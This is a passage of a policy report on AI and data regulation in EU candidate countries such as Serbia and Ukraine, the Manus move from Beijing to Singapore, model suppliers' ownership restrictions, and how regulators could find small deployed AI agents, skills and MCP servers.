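Serbia has no AI law yet. In August 2026 a state secretary in the science ministry announced that one would pass by the end of the year, according to *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* in the Belgrade weekly Vreme (6 October). Serbia needs the law to receive money from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, which pays for reforms. But in October Serbia still had only a working version of the law, not an official draft. A student-led list then won the parliamentary election, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). With a new government to form and less than four weeks left, Serbia is unlikely to meet the deadline.

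The business association NALED belongs to the group drafting Serbia's AI law. Its overview, *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, describes a text that closely follows the AI Act and divides systems into the same prohibited, high-risk, transparency and minimal-risk categories. The group had met only once when the overview was written, so the details may change.

Serbia's draft AI rules would cover companies that offer AI systems in Serbia, professional users there, and foreign companies whose systems people use there. NALED gives the example of a foreign chatbot service with no office in the country. Foreign producers would have to appoint a representative in Serbia, and NALED mentions no exception for low-risk products. Serbia would thus claim authority over a small builder in Munich much as the Union does over one in Belgrade, but it would be even less likely to succeed in enforcing its rules.

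The draft covers the supply and use of AI in Serbia, so it would mostly not apply to a Serbian company that sells only abroad. But it bans developing prohibited systems in Serbia as well as using them, including software that indiscriminately collects faces from the internet for recognition. A Serbian company like Clearview would therefore probably be illegal in Serbia even if all its customers were American.

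Unlike the AI Act, the draft defines an agent separately from a system or a model. The overview lists no special duties for agents, so the definition may make little practical difference. The Belgrade company's CV-screening agent would be high-risk, as it would be under EU law, if it filtered and ranked applicants for a Serbian employer. If it excluded people from particular social backgrounds, it could be prohibited.

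The fines are low for a large company but less so for a small one. At about 117 dinars to the euro, the maximums compare as follows.

| Breach | Serbian draft | AI Act, Belgrade company | AI Act, large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited systems | €17,000 | €42,000 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Technical duties for high-risk systems | €8,500 | €18,000 | €15 million or 3% |
| Wrong information to authorities | €17,000 | €6,000 | €7.5 million or 1% |

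The two founders would risk a fine nearly three times as large in Serbia as in the Union for misleading an authority. Serbia's maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties would also exceed the EU's for any small company with a turnover below about €283,000. The new AI Agency could also order a product off the Serbian market, which would matter more than the fine to a company with local customers.

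Some of the draft's duties are stricter than the EU's. A producer would have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least ten years, while the AI Act requires at least six months. For a CV screener, those logs could contain data about rejected applicants, and keeping it that long would be hard to justify under data protection law.

Developers of general-purpose models would have to register each model with the Agency before offering it in Serbia. A large American company might not register for such a small market, in which case the Belgrade company's supplier could be breaking Serbian law. Builders in the Union do not have this problem, because the AI Office supervises models for all 27 states.

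The timetable also looks too tight. Companies would have 12 months to bring existing systems into line, and the Agency would have the same 12 months to set up its register and accredit the first bodies that check high-risk systems. A company that needed an outside check might find nobody able to do it until its own deadline. Even if the law appeared in the official gazette on 31 December 2026, existing products would have until January 2028 to comply, about a month after the EU's high-risk rules start to apply to the CV-screening agent.

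Start-ups worry more about the burden. At a NALED event in June, Neda Trifunović of the start-up Reputeo warned that too much regulation without incentives could slow innovation. The draft offers a sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can test products under the Agency's supervision, often for free. Testing there might help a builder find faults before a German customer does, but it would not exempt the product from EU law.

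Ana Toskić Cvetinović of the organisation Partners Serbia told Vreme that the working version looks almost copied from the AI Act but leaves out the parts Serbia most needs, including human rights guarantees and independent supervision. The government would appoint the Agency's director and approve its budget. She also objects to the defence exemption. The AI Act leaves defence to the member states, so a country outside the Union that copies the exemption may end up with no AI rules for its military.

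### Serbia's data protection law

Serbia's 2018 data protection law is modelled on the GDPR. In CorD Magazine's *Accessing Digital Markets*, Danilo Krivokapić, director of the SHARE Foundation, calls it almost a word-for-word copy. Like the GDPR, it covers domestic companies even when they handle data about people abroad. The Belgrade company may therefore fall under both the Serbian law and the GDPR when it answers complaints from German shoppers.

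Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes enforcement of the Serbian law as active but relatively mild, with no significant fines so far.

On 30 July 2026 Serbia's justice ministry published a draft to replace the country's Personal Data Protection Law and took comments until 10 September. According to Mijatovic's *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, the law would grow from 102 articles to 175. A high-risk AI system would need an assessment of its effects on data protection and an opinion from the data protection commissioner. Developers could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data only "in exceptional cases". The Union, by contrast, is considering making legitimate interest easier to use for training. If both proposals pass, a builder that trains its own models could face a stricter rule in Serbia than in the Union.

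Serbia's draft data protection law would keep fines low. The privacy software firm Captain Compliance reports in *Serbia's Draft Personal Data Protection Law* that the normal maximum would stay at two million dinars, or about €17,000. An authority could fine up to about €85,000 if it can quantify the damage. The GDPR's upper limit for the same small company is €20 million.

The draft would help wrapper builders by adding standard clauses for sending data abroad from one processor to another. Serbia's present clauses cover only transfers from a controller to a processor, so they do not fit the Belgrade company, which is usually a processor sending shoppers' messages to another processor.

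### Ukraine's two stages

Ukraine has deliberately put off binding AI rules. Under its June 2024 White Paper, companies would first prepare with voluntary tools for two to three years, and parliament would then pass a law similar to the AI Act (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). *AI regulation* (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2025) gives target dates of 2027 for self-regulation and 2030 for legislation.

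The first stage includes a sandbox for AI and blockchain products, guidance for particular professions and a code of conduct that several leading technology companies have signed. Signatories promise to manage risks and report on how they follow the code. The White Paper also describes a planned method, based on the Council of Europe's work, for developers to rate their own product's risk to human rights as low, medium or high. A builder in Kyiv that ignored all of this would break no AI law, though Ukrainian law on personal data and intellectual property would still apply.

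The later law should have risk levels, a transition period and an authority that can impose penalties. It will not cover defence, because the government does not want to restrict its own military use of AI while Russia faces no such limits. The ministry was preparing the law by June 2026.

Ukraine joined the European AI Board in October 2025, presumably as an observer, since the AI Act reserves membership for member states. The Board coordinates how member states apply the Act. Ukrainian officials can learn how others interpret the rules before writing their own, but the Board does not investigate companies, and Ukraine's participation gives member states' authorities no power to act in Ukraine.

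Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting roughly estimates that compliance would cost Ukrainian companies tens of millions of euros in total over three to five years. His estimate, quoted in European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026), assumes that 10–15% of them will develop high-risk AI. Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies, so that would be about 24 to 36 companies. If 30 companies bore nearly all of a €30 million total, each would pay about €1 million, which is more than the Belgrade company's annual turnover.

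This is not the cost of a Ukrainian AI law, because many of these companies export or plan to, and they must meet the AI Act for their EU customers whatever the Ukrainian parliament does. A national law would add costs mainly for companies that sell at home. For products that are not high-risk, Yukhymenko expects compliance to be "less about money and more about discipline and time". He welcomes the Union's delays because they let Ukraine adopt the rules without haste, but warns that ignoring the rules would shut companies out of the EU market.

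### Five other candidates

*Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework* (Bojadzievska, Cabacenco and colleagues, 2025) covers Ukraine, Albania, Moldova and North Macedonia, with a focus on elections. All four had made important progress towards the GDPR but had barely started on the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and their regulators were short of resources. Moldova's new data protection law was due to take effect in August 2026, according to *EU applicant countries need to work on their data protection* (Linkomies).

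| Country | AI law | GDPR-style law | Law like the Digital Services Act | Working regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | None (2026) | New law due in August 2026 | Early stage (October 2025) | For data, with limited resources (October 2025); none designated for AI (2026) |
| Albania | Early stage (October 2025) | New law adopted in December 2024 | Early stage (October 2025) | For data, with limited resources (October 2025) |
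| Montenegro | None (2025) | Law of 2008, not yet aligned with the GDPR (2024) | None (2025) | For data (2024) |
| North Macedonia | Early stage (October 2025) | In force since 2020 | Early stage (October 2025) | For data, with limited resources (October 2025) |
| Türkiye | Bill of 2024, not adopted (2025) | Law of 2016, based on older EU rules; amended in 2024 | Own rules for large social networks since 2020 | For data, since 2017 |

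Montenegro's entries are the most likely to be out of date, because it has been adopting EU law quickly to finish its negotiations. Türkiye has its own platform rules, which require foreign social networks with more than a million daily users there to appoint a local representative. It can slow down access to networks that refuse, which is a more direct threat than any European authority could make against DeepSeek.

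### When candidates should copy EU law

Krivokapić and Muftić argue that the right time for a candidate country to adopt an EU digital law depends on how near the country is to joining and on who enforces the law. They say every candidate should adopt the substance of the GDPR now, because national authorities do nearly all of its enforcement and the other digital laws build on the GDPR. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act are harder to adopt because the Commission supervises the largest companies, and a candidate cannot take over that role.

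For these two laws, they recommend that Montenegro and Albania pass stand-by acts, which parliament adopts early but which take effect only on accession. The authorities can use the time in between to hire and train people. Ukraine and Moldova should adopt the most urgent parts first rather than rely on stand-by acts alone, because disinformation and foreign interference already threaten both countries.

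Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo may be five to ten years or more from joining the EU. A stand-by act there would have no certain start date and could leave people without protection for a decade. Krivokapić and Muftić suggest that these countries first establish what their laws lack and which institutions would do the work, then pass temporary laws on what matters at home. Serbia's working version is more ambitious. It also requires model companies to register with Serbia's own Agency, which seems to duplicate a task that would pass to the Commission on accession.

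They warn against replacing effective enforcement with "purely formal transposition", that is, copying the text of a law without enforcing it. Their concern applies to Serbia, where the Belgrade think tank CEP found that the country had completed one of seven planned steps in digital reform, with one more approved earlier (*First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda*, 2026). *2025 Commission report on Serbia* (2026) summarises a July 2026 resolution in which the European Parliament criticised the "persistent gap" between Serbia's laws and their implementation.

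The Commission has still encouraged Serbia to keep adopting laws. According to EUpravo zato's *2025 enlargement package in Brussels*, in November 2025 it called the country "moderately prepared" on digital matters and recommended alignment with the AI Act. Tying Growth Plan money to a date for passing the AI law rewards speed, and a government in a hurry will find it easier to copy the EU's text than to build an independent agency. This could hurt careful small builders, who would pay for compliance while less careful competitors learned that nobody checks.

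### What a builder saves by being in Belgrade

The arbitrage claim is easiest to test by comparing a company in a candidate country with a similar one just inside the Union. Zagreb, in Croatia, is about 400 kilometres from Belgrade. Suppose each city has a two-person company selling the same two agents.

| | Company in Belgrade | Company in Zagreb |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on sales to Germany | All | All |
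| AI Act duties on sales to Serbian shops for Serbian shoppers | None | Probably none |
| GDPR for Serbian shoppers' data | No, but the similar Serbian law applies | Yes |
| Representative in the Union | Required in some cases | Not required |
| Standard clauses to receive German customers' data | Normally required | Not required |
| Data protection authorities for cross-border cases | Any of 30 | Normally one in the lead |
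| Inspection of the office | Only by Serbian authorities | By Croatian authorities, including at Germany's request |
| Collecting a German fine at the company's home | Very difficult | Possible with Croatia's help |

Moving to Belgrade would not remove any duties on sales into the Union. Advantage Austria's *Pravni okvir za veštačku inteligenciju*, a law firm's presentation on the AI Act, explains this in Serbian for businesses there.

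The Belgrade company does save on purely local sales, but this depends more on where the customers are than on where the founders work. The Zagreb company probably has no obligations under the AI Act either when it sells to a shop in Niš. The Belgrade company has more local customers of this kind. To benefit, it would have to maintain a second, less compliant version of its product. For the customer-service agent, that would mean deleting the line that tells shoppers they are dealing with AI, which saves no money.

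A CV screener sold only to Serbian employers is a better example. Until Serbia passes its own law, the builder doesn't need a conformity assessment, quality system or technical file, all of which are expensive. But a company that sells only in Serbia is probably already based there, so it wouldn't be relocating.

The larger advantage of locating in Serbia is weaker enforcement, since EU authorities can reach little except the money that German customers owe the company. A founder who expects to break the law would value this protection, but one who means to comply gets only the extra paperwork of selling from abroad. Serbia therefore appeals most to the companies that regulators should worry about most. Even those companies would lose the business customers who ask for documents before signing a contract.

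### Whether AI companies move for this reason

A company may be in a candidate country for many reasons other than the AI Act, so its presence there proves little. Serbia taxes company profits at 15%, about half the German rate. On a profit of €100,000, that saves roughly €15,000 a year, nearly as much as the Belgrade company's maximum fine for most breaches of the Act, which it may never have to pay. Wages probably matter more than taxes or fines. If two developers each cost €30,000 a year less in Belgrade than in Munich, the company saves €60,000 annually.

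Other candidates also compete on tax. Moldova lets companies in its IT parks pay a single tax of 7% on turnover, and Ukraine offers a low rate of income tax to staff of companies in its Diia.City scheme. Ukraine has more than 6,100 specialists in AI and machine learning, by European Pravda's count. Politics also affects where people work. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, before the AI Act became law, thousands of Russian technology workers settled in Serbia, largely because they could enter without a visa.

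Most of the companies that complain about AI rules in these countries started there. Trifunović was worried about a Serbian law, and Yukhymenko writes about Ukrainian companies that want to enter the EU market. Neither case involves a company that came from elsewhere to avoid the AI Act.

Showing that the Act caused a move requires separating its effect from those of tax and wages. Builders of high-risk products have much more to gain from avoiding the Act than builders of computer games, but both pay the same taxes and hire from the same pool. If lighter AI rules attracted companies to Belgrade, CV-screening and credit-scoring firms should make up a growing share of the new arrivals. A founder's statement to investors would also be useful evidence, though few founders would put such a motive in writing. Without evidence of either kind, the best guide is the size of the possible savings,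 which look too small to justify a move for a company with EU customers.

### How accession would close the gap

All three laws would apply directly in Serbia from the day it joined. The shop in Niš would be in the Union, so the exemption for local sales would end. A Serbian market surveillance authority could inspect the Belgrade office, and the German authority could ask it to do so. Serbia would also join the system under which member states collect one another's fines.

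Accession would also benefit the company, which would no longer need a representative or standard clauses to receive German data. The Serbian data protection commissioner would normally lead any cross-border case under the GDPR. Accession might lower costs for a company that had already complied for its German customers.

How soon this happens varies greatly. Montenegro had provisionally closed 21 chapters by November 2026 and could close the rest by the end of the year if the member states agree, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026). Work on its accession treaty is well advanced. The Commission has given Albania, Moldova and Ukraine one-year roadmaps. A company that moved to Montenegro now to avoid EU enforcement might benefit for only a few years, and under a stand-by act the benefit would end all at once.

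Part of the gap could close before accession. Krivokapić and Muftić propose agreements between the Union and each Western Balkan country that would bring it into parts of the EU's digital system early. They point to the Commission's 2026 recommendation to negotiate such agreements on mobile roaming. An agreement on AI would be much harder because it would have to let authorities exchange evidence and act on each other's behalf, but it could give a German authority a Serbian authority to work with years before Serbia joined.

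It is impossible to predict when Serbia will join the EU. The New Union Post reports that the incoming government may put accession to a referendum. If voters rejected it, Serbia would become more like Singapore, which has no prospect of joining and is where the agent company Manus moved from Beijing. Founders in Belgrade would remain outside the direct reach of EU inspectors, but would still need a representative and special contracts to sell in EU cities such as Hamburg.

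## Manus: an agent company that moved from Beijing to Singapore

Manus is an agent that does research, builds websites and operates software for its users. It runs on models that other companies trained. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The move made little difference to EU authorities, who have no powers over an office in either city. The Chinese government kept far more influence over the company than the EU had, and in 2026 it forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus.

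### From launch to sale and back

Butterfly Effect dates from 2022, and its first product was a browser extension that offered several companies' AI models in one place, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In March 2025 it opened Manus to invited users, and videos of the agent at work spread quickly. The Decoder reported that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, together with open-source technology. In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million.

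Manus moved to Singapore in stages. It set up a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte., in 2023, under a parent company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Wire China (2026). The headquarters and the team followed in July 2025, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). By December, Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue and most of its staff worked in Singapore, Fortune (2025) reported.

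Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for at least $2 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. The Chinese authorities temporarily barred the founder, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026, China's office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to reverse it.

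Meta and Manus took about four months to separate. Tencent, HSG and other early investors planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus announced its return to independence and said it would delete some users' data dating from 29 December onwards. Those users could make a backup first and restore it two days later, TechNode (2026) reported. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Meta had announced the purchase on 29 December, so the requirement probably came from the order to separate the companies and not from a privacy law such as the GDPR.

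Manus has been independent again since 1 September. On 8 October it announced more than $500 million in new funding, at a valuation of $4 billion. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now leads the ownership. The overseas headquarters is still in Singapore and the travel bans are over, but all 17 jobs that Manus advertised that day were in Beijing. According to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), the company has also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong stock listing in 2027 or later.

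### Why it moved

Manus said it had always meant to be an international company, and that it left China to avoid foreign restrictions and use American models such as Claude. Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, reports this explanation but gives more weight to Benchmark's investment. American rules restrict investment in Chinese technology companies, and the group thinks Manus restructured and relocated to get through that screening. Chinese state media accused the company of washing off its Chinese identity to escape Chinese regulation.

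All of these explanations concern China and the United States, not EU rules. The founders also set up the Singapore company in 2023, before the Union adopted the AI Act. Manus is therefore poor evidence that AI companies relocate to avoid EU law. It is better evidence that they relocate for access to models and capital, and a founder in Belgrade already has more of that access than one in Beijing.

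### The same EU duties in both cities

Suppose a translator in Munich has subscribed to Manus since April 2025. The AI Act covers the company because it supplies her with an AI system in the Union, and the GDPR covers it if it intends to serve people there. This is true whether the company is based in Beijing or Singapore.

The company's documents suggest that it intends to serve people in the Union. Manus' *Platform Service Terms* (2025) include a clause that lets EU consumers keep the mandatory protections of their home country's law. The Manus privacy policy of April 2025 gives users in the European Economic Area a right to object to some uses of their data. Lawyers often copy such clauses from other companies' terms, so a court would also look at prices, languages and advertising. Still, these clauses make it hard for Manus to claim that it did not expect European customers.

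Both documents name Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. of Singapore, and The Wire China notes that the privacy policy has done so since the launch. The translator's contract was therefore with a Singapore company even while most of the team worked in China, and she would have to sue the same company after the move in July 2025.

The 2025 privacy policy names no representative in the Union and gives only an email address for complaints. If the GDPR applied, the company, like the builder of the inbox agent, needed a representative and had to name it in its privacy information. Manus may have named one in a later version.

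In the policy, Manus promises standard contractual clauses for data that leaves the Union. These do little for the translator, who deals with Manus directly, as Replika's users did with Luka, but they matter more when Manus passes her text to another company. Manus's *Data retention policy*, an undated entry in Slack's app directory, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the models and says that all customer data is stored on Amazon's servers in the United States. It also says that all processing takes place there, which is hard to reconcile with the use of Gemini, a Google model.

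Changes to Manus's product have affected its duties more than its move to Singapore did. In September 2026 it released Cue, an app whose agents have their own email addresses, telephone numbers and wallets. They can send messages, spend money within a budget and answer the telephone for their user, according to Wallstreetcn's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue*. The translator knows she is using AI, which the 2025 terms also disclose, but a client who calls her and reaches a Cue agent may not know. If the company offers Cue in the Union, it must ensure that such callers learn at the start of the conversation that they are talking to AI.

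The same release may have brought Manus under the Digital Services Act. Deutscher reports that Manus's new Cloud Computer can host websites, so Manus would have a hosting provider's duties if that service has a substantial connection to the Union. A company run from Beijing would have the same duties.

Manus has also outgrown the AI Act's relief for small firms. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that its revenue was running at about $500 million a year by June 2026. Its maximum fine for most breaches would be the higher of €15 million and 3% of annual revenue, which at that rate is €15 million.

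### What the move did change

The company's move to Singapore would have made some things easier for a German authority. Anyone can look up a Singapore company's registered address and directors. Singapore and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, but Singapore's courts work in English and are more used to foreign commercial claims. The treaty covers civil and commercial cases, so it would help the translator sue for damages more than it would help a regulator deliver a fine.

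The fine itself would still be very hard to collect, because Singapore's courts, like American ones, do not enforce foreign penalties. Singapore's data protection commission could choose to cooperate with a German authority, but EU law cannot require it to.

Meta's purchase changed much more than the move did, because Meta has offices and money in Ireland.

| | Run from Beijing | Run from Singapore | Owned by Meta |
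|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties towards users in Munich | All | All | All |
| Where to send papers | China, or the Singapore company | Singapore | Singapore, and perhaps Meta in Dublin |
| Regulator that might help | Chinese authorities, at their discretion | Singapore's commission, at its discretion | Irish authority, under EU law, if Meta's Irish company counts as the establishment |
| Collecting a fine at the company's home | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible in Ireland, if Meta is liable |
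| Manus's own money in the Union | Sums that app stores and payment companies owe it | The same | The same |

The third column depends on how closely Meta had tied Manus to its European business. *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争* (吕, 2026) reports that Meta let Manus keep its own brand and product, so an authority would have had to show that Meta's Irish company was involved, or that the law treated parent and subsidiary as one. Even so, Meta would have been far less likely than an independent company to ignore a letter about Manus. When China undid the purchase for its own security reasons, the EU lost its best chance of enforcing a decision against Manus.

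The last row of the table may be the most useful to an authority now. The App Store lists the Singapore company as the app's developer. If Apple's Irish company collects the translator's subscription, it owes Manus a share of the money, and an authority could try to claim that share in the same way as the Hamburg firm's unpaid invoices.

### Control by the companies that supply the model

A model company can stop a wrapper within minutes by closing its account, without a treaty or a court order. It may do so when its terms allow, and these commonly restrict where the customer may be, who may own it and what it may do with the model.

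Restrictions by country are the easiest to avoid, because a Chinese firm that a supplier won't sell to at home can open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy from there. Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) describes a ban on any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, even if it operates from another country.

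Manus could still buy Claude after the rule took effect, which The Wire China took as one sign that American firms no longer saw it as Chinese. The buyback puts that status in doubt. If Chinese investors now hold more than half of the shares, the rule as reported would exclude Manus, but they could "lead" the company with a smaller stake. It is not publicly clear whether Anthropic still supplies Manus.

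Two Serbian founders who own their whole company don't have this problem. If they sold 60% of it to an investor in Shenzhen, they could lose access to Claude even though their obligations under EU law hadn't changed. Anthropic's rule depends on who owns the company, while the three EU laws depend mainly on which market it serves. A company that ignores EU law could therefore keep its access under Anthropic's ownership rule, while one that complies could lose it.

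Anthropic designed the rule out of concern that Chinese entities could use its models for military and intelligence work, not to protect European users. It cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

Usage policies come closer to the content of EU law. A supplier that forbids sexual fakes imposes much the same limit as the AI Act's new ban, and it can act against an anonymous builder whom no authority has found. A policy may also require customers to obey all applicable laws, which would include the AI Act, but this clause mainly gives the supplier a reason to close an account after trouble starts. The Belgrade company could not learn from it how to write a technical file, and the supplier has little reason to check whether the company has written one.

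Manus's terms pass responsibility to its customers. They forbid any use that AI rules class as "prohibited" or "high-risk", make users responsible for monitoring and approving what they do with the output, and limit the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous three months. If the translator's agency used Manus to rank job applicants, it would break the contract and might become the provider of a high-risk system. Because Manus bans such uses, it might not have to help the agency comply.

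The ban still has some use, since a careful customer will read it and choose another product for recruitment. The terms also let Manus use customers' data to monitor whether they comply, but do not require it to. Manus has a reason not to monitor closely, because it earns money from each subscription.

Contracts are most substantive on data protection. In the Slack entry, Manus says its model suppliers have agreed to keep none of the data it sends them. This reduces the risk to the translator's clients, whose documents she may upload. Manus also answers questions there about subcontractors and server locations, which suggests that a business intermediary can obtain information few consumers would ask for. However, a supplier that keeps no record of requests will find it harder to notice when a wrapper breaks the supplier's usage policy.

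### Switching to a model nobody can withdraw

A wrapper that loses its account can buy from another supplier or run an open-weight model on its own or rented servers. Manus could probably switch, since Wallstreetcn reports that it is already working with Chinese model makers on a product for China. The Belgrade company could also switch, but it would have to retest its agents and might get worse answers.

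After the switch, no model company could close the builder's account. The model's licence might still forbid certain uses, but the company that published the model usually couldn't see what a builder in Belgrade did with it. The server provider could still cut the builder off, although it knows less about the product than a model supplier does and is easier to replace.

The builder's EU duties would stay the same, because it would still be the provider of the system. Some duties would become harder to meet, because the AI Act exempts most providers of openly licensed models from giving builders technical documentation. The builder could inspect and test the model more fully than an API allows, but two founders may not have the skill or the time.

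Strict terms could therefore push the least careful builders towards models that nobody supervises. The risk seems modest for most ordinary wrappers, because an API is convenient and their business customers like a familiar supplier. It is greater for products that no large supplier would accept, such as ClothOff.

### Why China could undo the deal

China enforced an order against a company based abroad, which European data protection authorities have mostly failed to do. It ordered a change in the ownership of Manus, a Singapore-based company with an American buyer, and the parties complied within months. Clearview, by contrast, had still not paid its Dutch fine a year after the decision.

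China could enforce the order because it still had power over much of what mattered to Manus. The founders could not leave the country for a time. The original company was in Beijing, and several of the main investors were Chinese firms that could hardly defy their own government. Those investors also had the money to buy Manus back, so Meta could comply without losing what it had paid. Meta may also have wanted to cooperate because Chinese companies spend heavily on advertising on its platforms.

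The deal was also an unusually easy target because it was a single, public transaction between known companies, and the authorities could tell whether the parties had reversed it. Checking how an agent treats each user's data would have taken much more work. The order is not evidence that China could make Manus follow Chinese product rules for customers in Munich.

Lianhe Zaobao's source thinks the case could guide how China treats other multinational companies with Chinese roots, particularly in AI. Founders may also learn from it to leave China earlier, before they have built anything the government wants to keep.

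The EU has no comparable power over the Belgrade company. The founders are Serbian, live and wrote the software in Serbia, and need no European investor. Their connection to the Union is their German customers. An authority can use that connection to stop sales or claim unpaid invoices, but not to decide who owns the company.

A founder who left Berlin for Belgrade would be easier to reach, because she might still have a flat, a bank account and family in Germany. A German authority could collect a fine from her personally if it had legal grounds to hold her liable. But it could not bar her from leaving the country because her chatbot lacked a notice, and few Europeans would want it to have that power.

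## How many deployed agents a regulator could find

Manus is easy for a regulator to find because it has had news coverage and is one of 30 products in the AI Agent Index, a detailed public survey of agents on the market. The Belgrade company's products would not appear there. Before an authority can apply any of the three laws to a builder of that size, it has to learn that the product exists and who runs it.

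### The AI Agent Index

The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), used AI research tools to collect 95 candidates and then applied three groups of criteria. First, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. Second, it had to be prominent, which meant having 10,000 internet searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry safety initiatives. Third, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming and suitable for general tasks. Thirty agents met the criteria by the cut-off of 31 December 2025.

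Of the 30 agents in the Index, 21 come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies in China. The other four come from SAP and n8n in Germany, Opera in Norway, and Manus, which the Index lists under the Cayman Islands. Only the two German agents come from inside the Union, so even prominent agents mostly come from developers outside it.

Half of the agents refer to a published AI safety framework, and ten have no documented framework. Five have no documented compliance with common security or quality standards. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Manus had public information in only one of the eight safety categories. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI, although the survey predates the AI Act's disclosure duty.

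These figures describe what companies publish, and a company may do more than that. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments. An authority can back its questions with a fine, but even large companies seem to disclose little when they don't have to.

The Belgrade company would fail two of the criteria, because it is too small and each of its agents does only one job. A CV-screening agent from a billion-dollar company would also be excluded for doing only one job. The Index therefore leaves out many of the specialised products subject to the AI Act's heaviest duties. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller agents may behave differently, and mention a commercial directory with more than 600 entries.

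Nearly all of the agents studied run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which could help an authority find small builders too. If the same is true of the many small products with few users each, three American companies have accounts for most of the builders. But the AI Office's power to question model companies concerns those companies' own compliance, and probably does not cover a list of their customers.

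### Counting the long tail

Nobody keeps a complete register of agents on the EU market. Once the high-risk rules start, providers will have to enter most systems for the listed sensitive uses in an EU database. This will help authorities find the providers that comply. For everything else, the best evidence comes from researchers who have searched where builders publish their work.

Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users create and share, are the oldest large group of deployed agents. To count them, *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) searched OpenAI's GPT Store for the 10,000 most common English words. Skills, which are newer, are files of instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a particular task. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected them from two large directories, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) repeatedly copied ClawHub, the skill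 store for the agent OpenClaw.

Many agents also reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole public registry of these servers. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, using software packages, security certificates, directories and settings files people left on GitHub.

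| Where | When | Number found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 2025 | 651,022 custom GPTs | *When GPT Spills the Tea* |
| Two skill directories | January 2026 | 98,380 skills | *Do Not Mention This to the User* |
| ClawHub | July 2026 | 68,096 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| Public MCP registry | August 2026 | 21,643 servers | Kraishan |
| Wider MCP search | November 2026 | 332,130 remote addresses | Pouryousef and colleagues |

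None of the five rows counts agents or companies. Skills and servers are components, and one person can publish many of them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) found 2,392 publishers behind a sample of 6,309 skills. The Belgrade company's products would not appear in any row because it sells them by direct contract.

The last two rows show how much an official list can miss. The wider search found about 15 times as many addresses as the registry has servers, though addresses and servers are not quite the same unit. Only 101,363 of those addresses answered an anonymous request and listed their tools. Another 159,724, almost half, required credentials. A market surveillance official could open accounts under a false identity, but only one service at a time.

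The market also changes quickly. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days in the spring of 2026, before growth slowed. At an hour per listing and 1,600 working hours a year, one official would need about 41 years to review them all, and by then most would be different products. Among MCP servers with more than one version, Kraishan found that 51% had changed what they advertised, mostly without notice, and that 4% had moved to a different host under the same name. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skills went offline and the store stopped showing users' comments. An authority that wants to prove what a product did earlier therefore has to keep its own copy.

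Regulators could run broad automated checks for anything a program can test from outside. Pouryousef and colleagues contacted all 332,130 addresses on a single day, then sent test queries to tools on 88,913 servers to look for advertisements. They found ads on 226 servers, and only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label. One of the standards they used was the Digital Services Act's advertising rule, which many of these operators may not have to follow because it applies to online platforms and exempts small ones. A regulator could search for missing AI notices in much the same way.

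### Missing privacy policies and unnamed developers

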